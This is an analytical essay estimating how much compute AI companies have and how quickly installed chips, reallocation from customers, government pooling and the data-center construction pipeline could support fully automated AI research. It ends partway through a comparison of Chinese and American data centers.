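According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), the hardware a company uses to train a human-level language model could then run millions of copies of it at once. A rough calculation with invented figures gives a similar number. Suppose a training run processes 50 trillion tokens in 100 days, and training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating one. The same chips could then generate 1.5 trillion tokens a day, enough for three million AI researchers each using 500,000 tokens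 a day. The real number would be lower, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train.

The second objection is stronger. Once every chip runs the new AI, that surplus is gone, and the workforce can grow only if the company gets more chips or reduces the compute the AI needs to run.

### Counting the AI workforce

Chan and colleagues reached their estimate of about 20 million AI researchers by dividing OpenAI's daily token output by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. They took the 500,000 from a test of AI research skills, in which models used that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. They think a researcher-day could take anywhere from 50,000 to 5 million tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

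The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025. It estimates OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways:

- **From the chips.** OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and used 44% of it to run models. That share could do about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, needed 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.
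- **From usage.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with another quarter added for other software that uses the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work is harder. The table compares several answers, including one based on Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, where an H100 does an hour of expert labor in half an hour.

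| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought, at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens used on the AI research test (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Tokens used on METR's software tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Half an H100-hour per hour of labor (Milkweed) | Not used | 2.9 million |
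| Calculations done by a human brain (Epoch AI) | Not used | 100,000 |

The Milkweed row applies that ratio to the 480,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI used to run models. The row is only a partial check because the ratio draws on the same AI research test that Chan and colleagues used.

The brain estimate is far below the others. It assumes that an AI worker needs as many calculations as a brain, but models seem to need hundreds of times fewer on tasks they can already do. Epoch AI leaves this estimate out and combines its other two rows into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

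These figures are somewhat out of date. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI's compute would have more than doubled between October 2025 and December 2026. The number of workers would have grown by the same factor if each still needed the same amount of compute to run.

The estimates count workers only on tasks that AI can do, so none of them shows that OpenAI has millions of AI researchers today. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They also note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

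### If expert-level AI costs more to run

The weakest assumption in the estimate of 20 million is that expert-level AI will need no more computation to run than today's systems. The figure of 500,000 tokens is what models used in runs of up to eight hours, whether or not they did a full day's expert work. A system that could do the work might be a larger model, which needs more calculations per token, and it might also think for longer, which takes more tokens. These increases multiply, so a model that needs five times as many calculations per token and 20 times as many tokens needs 100 times as much computation.

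| Running cost, compared with today's systems | AI researchers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| 10 times | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million |
| 100 times | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 |
| 10,000 times | 2,000 | 200 to 20,000 |

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. A company with 3,000 could run more AI researchers on its chips than it has human ones unless each AI researcher needed about 6,700 times as much compute as estimated, or 670 times as much at the low end of the range. The size of the AI workforce is therefore very uncertain, but the first condition for the sufficiency point would probably hold even if expert-level AI needed much more compute.

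Other forecasts start with a smaller workforce. One example in Forethought's analysis begins with 30,000 AI researchers that each think 30 times as fast as a person, equivalent to about 900,000 people. Chan and colleagues' method gives the same number if expert-level AI needs about 22 times as much compute to run as today's systems.

A company might have enough chips to run such AI but not find it worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. An AI that cost 100 times as much to run would cost $100 to $1,000 for the same work. A company trying to start a takeoff might pay that, but most customers would not, so the AI might get little use outside research.

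### Sharing the experiments

The second condition is harder to meet. If OpenAI used 44% of its 1.1 million H100 equivalents to run models, it had about 620,000 left for training and experiments. That is about 200 chips for each of 3,000 human researchers, but only one for every 32 AI researchers if 20 million of them had to share.

Having less compute slows a researcher down, but perhaps less than proportionally. Forethought cites interviews, conducted for the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI researchers expected to make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with 1/900 of the compute would work at about 22% of normal speed.

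Forethought's definition of full automation includes a 900-fold increase in research labor. At 22% of normal speed, 900 times the labor does about 200 times as much research. Adjusted for duplicated work using Forethought's λ of 0.6, software progress would be about 24 times as fast. AI 2027 used the same interviews with some further assumptions and got 21 times.

Both results extrapolate from an answer about one tenfold cut to almost three successive tenfold cuts. Below a certain size, an experiment may show nothing useful, however carefully the researcher designs it. The calculation also implies that σ is 1, and a lower σ would make the speed-up smaller.

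A company would therefore probably run fewer than the 20 million AI researchers its chips could support at today's compute use per researcher. It could run one million and use the other 95% of its inference compute for experiments, which would add about 460,000 H100 equivalents. Each AI researcher would then have about one chip for experiments, over 30 times as much as if the company ran all 20 million.

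### How quickly a shortage can disappear

A company far short of the sufficiency point may still reach it soon, because its stock of chips grows while the compute needed for a given ability falls. If the stock grows 2.2-fold a year and the compute needed falls tenfold, the ratio of compute needed to compute owned falls 22-fold a year.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the company needs 100 times as much compute as it has.

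| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Stock grows 2.2-fold a year | Stock grows 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 900-fold | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |

Epoch AI based the 2.2-fold growth rate on OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. The second column uses the midpoint of the three- to fourfold growth that 80,000 Hours gives for the leading companies.

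Estimates of the fall in running costs differ much more. 80,000 Hours puts it at over threefold a year. Chan and colleagues cite a study of prices in which the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as matching GPT-4 on a mathematics test, fell 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level. Part of that fall came from better hardware, which doesn't lower the cost of running chips a company has already installed, and part may have come from competition reducing sellers' profits. The tenfold row is therefore plausible but somewhat optimistic for installed chips, and the 900-fold row is an extreme case.

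When the compute needed falls quickly, growth in the stock of chips matters much less. Raising chip growth from 2.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year saves over two years if the compute needed stays constant, but only about two months if it falls tenfold.

Counting chips would therefore mislead a government. In the 1.5-year case, the company's stock just over triples before it reaches the sufficiency point, and software supplies the remaining 31-fold improvement. At that point, an official who knew the original requirement and tracked only hardware would believe the company had about 3% of the compute it needed. A year later, if both trends continued, the company would have 22 times the compute it needed.

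The amount of compute needed may also fall unevenly. A single discovery that cut it tenfold overnight would shorten the 5.8-year wait by 2.9 years, even if software never improved again.

Experiments could keep the gap open longer. If useful tests have to stay close in size to the largest training runs, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms do not reduce the compute those tests need. Suppose that half of the 100-fold requirement is for experiments and stays fixed, while the half for running AI researchers falls tenfold a year. With the stock growing 2.2-fold a year, the gap takes about five years to close instead of 1.5. It would take even longer if the training runs kept growing, because the tests would have to grow with them.

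### The same discovery with few chips and with many

The effect of the number of installed chips is easiest to see when the software is identical. Suppose two companies, each with 2,000 human researchers, discover the same method for automating all AI research, but one has 1,000 chips and the other has a million. Each AI researcher needs one chip and works as well as a person. Both companies use half their chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments.

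| | 1,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on the first day | 500 | 500,000 |
| Size compared with the human staff | One-quarter | 250 times |
| Chips for experiments | 500 | 500,000 |

The larger company is already well past the first condition. At the smaller one, the AI researchers add a quarter to the workforce. If its chip stock grows 2.2-fold a year and the compute needed to run each AI researcher falls threefold a year, they will match the human staff in about nine months and reach 500,000 in about three years and eight months. Both would happen somewhat sooner if the AI researchers sped up software progress. Outsiders would still have years to watch an expensive new kind of AI become common, whereas the larger company's workforce would grow 250-fold as soon as it installed the software.

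In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg suggests preparing institutions for a sudden breakthrough of the second kind. He expects this to be very hard, because few groups would have reason to maintain expensive protections against something that seems unlikely.

The comparison is unrealistic in one respect, because the two companies are not equally likely to make the discovery. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that developers with more hardware can rely more on brute force and less on understanding. A company with 1,000 chips also could not train a leading modern model, and any company that could would probably have enough chips to run many copies.

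The small-stock case is still possible if the AI is affordable to train but very expensive to run, for example because it reaches expert level only by working on each problem for an extremely long time. A company might then show that AI can do all of its research long before it could afford to replace its staff. If it published the result and the running cost, outsiders would have a usable warning. If 100 times more chips were needed than existed, the stock grew 2.2-fold a year and the number needed fell tenfold a year, they would have about a year and a half before there were enough chips.

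## Moving existing chips from customers to research

A company can own or rent enough chips for automated AI research but use many of them to serve customers. It can move those chips to research without a new factory or data center. It can also take chips from other internal projects or rent them from another company willing to do so.

### How companies divide their compute

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training of models it released. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, the final training of one of those models, GPT-4.5, took about 63,000 chips running for four months at a little over $2 an hour each, or nearly $400 million. Epoch AI says the other $4.5 billion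 went to basic research, experiments and generating artificial training data.

These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. They presumably leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own products.

The share of OpenAI's compute that went to customers grew in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that compute was split roughly evenly between customers and research that year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research rose to about $9 billion, but spending on customers grew faster.

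Anthropic moved the other way. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the form a US company files before selling shares to the public. The filing lists $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

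| Company and period | Research and development | Customers | Gain if research took everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | 2-fold |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Over two-thirds | Under a third | Less than 1.5-fold |

The table uses shares of spending, which match shares of chips only roughly, and it assumes that everything not spent on customers already goes to research. The possible gains are small because these companies already use at least half of their compute for research.

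A company can get a larger increase in one kind of research by taking chips from another use. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for artificial training data, and about 20% each for training runs and customers. It projects only 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers themselves. If the company moved the customers' share to the AI researchers, it could run three to five times as many, though they would all have to share the same compute for experiments. The rapid growth of AI coding work within OpenAI's research compute was a shift of this kind.

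### What a one-time move is worth

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 25,000 of them for research. If it moves the other 75,000 to research, its research compute grows fourfold. Without the move, that increase would take about 1.8 years at the growth rate of 2.2-fold a year used earlier.

Now suppose the company started with a fifth of all chips and also gains the rest. Its research chips then increase from 25,000 to 500,000, a factor of 20, which equals about 3.8 years of growth.

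The 2.2-fold rate is probably too low for 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. The next table shows how many years of growth each jump equals if compute grows as fast as spending.

| Jump in research compute | Growing 2.2-fold a year | Growing 3-fold a year | Growing 4-fold a year |
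|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2-fold | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4-fold | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

In 2026, Anthropic would therefore save less than four months of waiting by moving every chip that serves customers to research. The fourfold jump is more realistic for a company like Google or Meta, whose AI lab uses only part of a much larger fleet.

The move can happen only once, and it does not make research compute grow faster afterward. In the example, research compute jumps from 25,000 chips to 100,000, then grows to 220,000 after one year and 484,000 after two. Without the move, it would have been 55,000 and 121,000. Research compute stays four times as large as it would have been, but it grows 2.2-fold a year either way. Someone who measured growth only over the year of the move would see an 8.8-fold increase and might wrongly expect another.

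Moving chips to research gradually can hide a slowdown in total compute growth for a while. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that companies could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, training's share has to grow about 2.3-fold a year to sustain fivefold growth. At that rate, a share that starts at 20% reaches 100% in about two years, and training compute then grows only as fast as the total.

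The company's compute may even grow more slowly after the move, because customers pay for new chips. If losing customers cut that growth from 2.2-fold to 1.5-fold a year, then after about 3.6 years the company would have less research compute than if it had kept them. That would deter a company planning for ordinary business, but it would be a much weaker deterrent for one that expected a takeoff to be over within two years.

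Once AI does all the research, a company with four times the research compute can run four times as many AI researchers and four times as many experiments. This quadruples research effort in Whitfill and Wu's formula, whatever the value of σ. With Forethought's allowance for duplicated work, progress would be about 2.3 times as fast.

### What holds a company back

Moving chips from customers to research is so expensive that no company would do it in normal times. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. Each dollar of compute moved to research would therefore have cost it more than $5 in sales, and moving all the customer compute would have raised research compute by less than half.

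It could afford to for a while, though. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the filing, *AI*. Its compute spending in the third quarter is nearly $10 billion, according to You. With no revenue, the cash would cover compute at that rate for over three years, or for about 15 months if the bill kept growing fourfold a year. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods. Even so, a company convinced that a takeoff had begun could probably pay for most of the 17 months in the earlier calculation.

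Contracts with suppliers make the decision riskier, because Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whether or not it has customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion, of which 70% cannot be canceled. But the same contracts secure the chips, and a company that has to pay for them anyway may as well use them for research. Contracts with customers could be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each pay over $100,000 a year, and many of them presumably have contracts it could not drop.

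A company also lacks control over some of the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move this compute to research. The cloud companies could also take back capacity when it is most valuable. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 warns investors of this risk, because the company's main suppliers develop AI themselves and might put their own needs first. In a takeoff, Google would have strong reasons to want its chips for Google DeepMind.

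Investors might object to losing the revenue, but at Anthropic they could do little to prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule that trust. Mowshowitz also reads automated AI research as the core of the business plan, so shareholders would have little basis for claiming they weren't told. They could still refuse to provide more money, which would matter once the company ran low on cash.

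The technical limits on moving chips to research depend on how the company wants to use them. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over a very fast network, and chips that serve customers may sit in smaller groups at many sites. But final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and a chip that runs a chatbot can run an AI system that does research just as well. Unsuitable networks would be a serious problem mainly if useful experiments had to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

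Different kinds of chips also need different software, and a company without a system for using several kinds might need months to adapt its research code to unfamiliar ones. Anthropic has already done much of that work for ordinary business reasons. It has built a system that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini quotes the company as saying that this took "years of significant investment".

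### Companies that have already moved compute

Companies can shift chips between uses within a day. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic capped usage during peak hours and, according to a person familiar with the matter, schedules training around those hours to reduce costs. The same chips can train a model while customers are asleep. Capping usage risks losing customers to competitors, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's caps by saying it would double its own limits.

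It is less clear that the caps were meant to free chips for research. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, as saying the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes customers harder to serve. The digest interprets the limits on customers as a result of this policy. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) instead connects tighter limits at Anthropic and its competitors with pressure to turn costly compute into revenue. Both explanations could be true. Either way, Anthropic was restricting customers at busy times, which is much less drastic than taking most of their chips.

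Renting a rival's data center can add much more. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. clawdbytes (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, puts Colossus 1 at the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 added about a quarter to that total. Colossus 1 was equal to about half of what xAI, now part of SpaceX, had at the end of 2025.

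Between May and October, Anthropic expanded the arrangement in a series of deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. It is unclear how long Anthropic needed to get its own work running on the chips. But the slowest stages of adding new compute were already complete, and a company used to several kinds of chips would probably need weeks rather than months.

The deal is surprising because SpaceX competes with Anthropic. SpaceX rented out the chips because they earned more that way, but it might not have done so if it had believed a takeoff was starting. A company that waited until then to look for spare capacity could find that nobody would sell it any, so it would be much better off with a lease already signed.

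### When a government pools the chips

A government could combine the compute of companies that would not agree to share it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in both the United States and China. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from over 100 people. It is an informed guess about what governments might do, so it is not evidence of how quickly they would combine the compute.

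In the American case, the leading company, OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI compute. Officials consider using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to give OpenBrain the data centers of companies that have fallen behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president does this within months, and OpenBrain's share rises to 50%. That 2.5-fold increase is equal to about 14 months of growth at 2.2-fold a year, or eight months at fourfold a year.

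In the Chinese case, the government starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. Over about a year, the best researchers join a group led by the company DeepCent and share their compute. The group soon has almost half of China's AI compute, and most new chips go to one site beside a nuclear power plant. But China has only about 12% of the world's AI compute in the scenario, so the group has about 6%, far less than OpenBrain has before any pooling.

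Based on real figures, the jump could be somewhat larger than the American one. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading US developers used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used 1.7 million. Giving OpenAI all of this compute would have multiplied its total by 3.5. If half of OpenAI's chips had been serving customers and all five developers' compute had gone to its research, its research compute would have grown sevenfold.

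The 20-fold jump in the earlier example is close to the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With half of that going to research, taking every AI chip in the world, which is more than any single government controls, would have increased its research compute 13- to 20-fold.

A US president would have to deal with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But these companies rent much of it to others, and seizing it would cut off businesses that had nothing to do with the race. The owners could also go to court. A lawsuit would delay the transfer only if a judge suspended the order during the case, and a government that cited national security might well persuade the judge not to, at least at first.

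OpenBrain could run AI researchers and small experiments on the chips without moving them, as Anthropic does with SpaceX's chips. It seems plausible that switching chips its software already supported would take a few weeks to a few months after the order, and planning beforehand would shorten this. A company used to Nvidia's chips would need longer to switch Google's own chips to research, though a large workforce of AI programmers would speed up the conversion.

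Combining the sites for one enormous training run would be much harder, because the links between them would be far slower than the network inside a data center. The months-long American timetable in *AI 2027* is therefore believable for running more AI researchers but optimistic for training a much larger model. The Chinese plan to concentrate new chips at one site would still face the usual construction delay.

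## Data centers built before they are needed

The construction delay begins when a company places an order, whether or not it expects a takeoff. In the earlier example, a company that could get chips from existing factories needed 34 months to add them. If it orders on the day AI takes over its research, construction delays the takeoff by all 34 months. If it placed the same order 28 months earlier to serve chatbot customers, the delay is only six months, because most of the construction happens while AI is still too weak to turn the extra chips into a takeoff.

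Companies are now building data centers early for ordinary commercial reasons. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. If the takeoff needs no more chips than companies have already ordered, each month of construction completed before AI automates research removes a month of waiting afterward.

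### What counts as committed

The committed pipeline includes only what companies have already ordered or started to build, not what they have only announced. Epoch AI includes a planned data center in its database only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. In practice, this limits the database's coverage to the next two to three years, about as long as a very large data center takes to build.

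A data center project can continue after its first customer leaves. OpenAI planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since joined the developer, Crusoe, on the adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Warning time depends little on which of several leading companies gets the chips.

### Orders and building sites in late 2026

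US companies report many of their signed contracts in quarterly filings. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the figures for September 30, 2026. Purchase commitments cover servers, energy and other goods that the company has agreed to buy but has not received. The last column covers signed leases, mostly for data centers, that have not started.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Part due soon | Leases not yet started |
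|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $924 billion | $213 billion within 12 months | $131 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $167 billion by the end of 2027 | $356 billion |
| Amazon (property and equipment only) | $160 billion | $78 billion by the end of 2027 | $165 billion |

Sean warns against adding these figures because the companies count differently. When a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay in its multiyear contracts, while Amazon counts the least. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it could cancel, and Microsoft gives no total.

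*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg added up Big Tech's commitments, including Oracle's, and counted $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. The total is a poor guide to how much compute will arrive in the next two years, because some of the leases run for 30 years, some of Alphabet's energy contracts last until 2054, and the total includes films and other content.

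At the end of September, Alphabet had $145 billion of assets still under construction or assembly, more than the $132 billion it had spent on capital projects in the first nine months of the year. It had therefore already bought a great deal of equipment that was not yet in use.

Amazon has firm contracts for $64 billion of property and equipment for 2027 and $25 billion for 2028. It has not yet signed binding contracts for most of its 2027 spending, which it expects to be "meaningfully more" than the $220 billion it is spending in 2026. Alphabet has committed itself further ahead, with agreements that reserve suppliers' production capacity until as late as 2032.

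Dollars are a poor measure of compute, so Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual data centers and when each stage will open. Its estimates from June 2026 add up to the following totals, in H100 equivalents.

| Date | Compute at the tracked sites | Compared with June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 7.4 million | 1 |
| End of 2026 | 12.9 million | 1.7 times |
| End of 2027 | 21.4 million | 2.9 times |
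| April 2028 | 29.5 million | 4.0 times |

Projects that companies had already started by June quadruple the total in 22 months. That is about 2.1-fold growth a year, close to the 2.2-fold used in earlier examples. The pipeline also continues past April 2028. These estimates include only about 310,000 H100 equivalents at OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, while Epoch AI's later projection for the site is 4.2 million by the end of 2028.

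The exact dates are less reliable than the overall growth. Five sites provide over half of the increase. One of them, Meta's Hyperion, adds 3.7 million H100 equivalents on January 1, 2028, so a delay of a few months would noticeably lower the April total.

Other counts suggest the whole industry is growing at least as quickly. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction worldwide and forecast that 50 gigawatts will open in 2027. They identify over 24 gigawatts at just 40 campuses that are in an advanced stage of construction and due that year, which is close to the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25 gigawatts for all 2027 openings. Most of those campuses already have cooling and electrical equipment installed outside. They sell this data to investors, which is a reason for some caution about the forecast, but satellite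 images can show whether the equipment is there.

At Colossus 2, xAI's newer data center in Memphis, a gigawatt supports about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. At that ratio, 24 gigawatts would support about 28 million, roughly twice the world's entire AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures give a similar number. The sites it tracks add 8.6 million H100 equivalents in 2027, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that these sites account for roughly 27% of the world's AI compute. If the rest grows in proportion, the world will add about 32 million that year. Both calculations are rough, and the first assumes that all 24 gigawatts are for AI.

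The supply of buildings is also more certain than the supply of chips to fill them. Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could move from data centers to chips, and TSMC doesn't expect its large increase in supply until 2028 and 2029. Some data centers may therefore open partly empty. Even an empty one shortens the delay in adding compute, because a company with a powered building needs only the chips.

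### The same AI in 2027 and in 2032

In two hypothetical worlds, one company's AI reaches the same level of research automation. In the first, this happens in 2027, at the height of data center construction. The company has a million chips, and that number has been growing 2.2-fold a year. It has already ordered all the chips it will receive in the next year and half of those it will receive the year after.

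In the second world, automation comes in 2032. The boom continues until 2029, and then growth in the company's stock slows to 10% a year. The company still orders equally far ahead.

| | Automation in 2027 | Automation in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running on the first day | 1.0 million | 6.4 million |
| Already ordered, arriving in year 1 | 1.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Already ordered, arriving in year 2 | 1.3 million | 0.4 million |
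| Total after two years with no new order | 3.5 million | 7.4 million |
| Growth over the two years | 3.5-fold | Less than 1.2-fold |

In the 2027 world, the pipeline more than triples the company's compute before any new order could make much difference. If the takeoff needs three million chips, the company has them after about 19 months. A government that banned new orders on the first day would not delay that date.

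In the 2032 world, the pipeline adds few chips, but the company already has twice as many as it needs, so waiting for chips does not delay the takeoff. The slowdown came too late to restore that delay. Even a slowdown in 2027 would have been too late, because the chips already on order would have brought the company's total to 3.5 million by 2029.

If the takeoff needs eight million chips, both companies have to order more. In 2027 the factories are full, and the last 4.5 million chips may take most of the 57 months needed to build a new factory and bring it into use. In 2032 the company is only 1.6 million chips short. After three years of weak demand, chip factories and powered buildings may have spare capacity, and the chips could then arrive in about nine months.

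The slowdown does help if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. A large stock of chips then gives little advantage if the training runs have grown with it, and further progress depends on adding more chips. The 2027 company could expand 3.5-fold without a new decision, but the 2032 company would soon have to place a large order. That order would also be easier to notice after three quiet years than during a boom.

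### What would slow the boom

The main objection to treating the delay as used up is that the stock of chips may soon grow more slowly. Lead times may lengthen as projects get larger, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in size adds about a year. Suppliers may also fail to keep up with demand, or investors may lose patience. If growth slows, AI would have more time to reach full research automation before enough chips were installed.

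Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers moved it up to a year later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their group has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so the dates are outdated, but the size of the shift still gives an idea of how much a slowdown might matter.

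The best evidence for a coming slowdown is financial. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of $62 billion over the past 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Stanciuc reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the industry's AI spending may never pay off.

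Yet the companies plan to spend more. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. That increase is over four times their current free cash flow, so they would need much higher revenue or a lot of borrowed money. A loss of confidence among lenders could therefore end the boom sooner than a shortage of land or electricity.

Some data center capacity is arriving later than expected, but at least one site is now expected earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI now projects that Hyperion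 will be complete in 2028, having previously expected late 2029 or 2030.

Local opposition has had less effect than the polls might suggest. A Gallup survey found that 71% of American adults oppose AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which lists eight contested, blocked or canceled projects. The list is probably incomplete, but Epoch AI tracks 96 large sites operating or under construction. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports delays, cancellations and local bans but finds that developers are still starting many more projects.

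Census figures also show rapid growth. US spending on data center buildings, excluding the servers inside, rose 73% in a year to a record annual pace of $85 billion (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). Together, the evidence makes rapid growth until early 2028 much more likely than not. After that, growth depends largely on orders that companies have not yet placed.

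### After an investment slump

A slump would take time to affect the stock of chips. If companies placed no new orders after the end of 2026 but finished the projects they had started, compute at the sites Epoch AI tracks would still grow 2.3-fold by April 2028. An official who watched only the number of working chips would see a boom for more than a year after investment had stopped.

Companies would probably abandon some projects, especially those that had barely begun, but others would be expensive to leave. Meta cannot cancel the contracts that make up its $455 billion of commitments, and Alphabet's energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount and to pay substantial fees if it withdraws. A nearly finished data center whose owner ran out of money would also appeal to a buyer at a low enough price.

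Chips already running would remain after the slump. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, so chips installed in 2027 could run until about 2033. The six-year figure is an accounting estimate, and a company may replace its chips earlier or keep them longer. Google expects its data centers to last 7 to 40 years, so many buildings and their power supplies could support a second generation of chips without new construction.

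A slump could even make it easier to gather enough chips for automated research. If customer demand fell, cloud companies would again have spare chips and rental prices would drop. An AI company that still had money could then rent in days the chips it would have waited years for during the boom. The slump would delay a takeoff mainly if it left AI companies unable to pay, or if the takeoff needed far more compute than had been installed during the boom.

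### A longer delay in China

Chinese companies get much less compute from the pipeline than American ones do. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026 that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | About 1.1 million |
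| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
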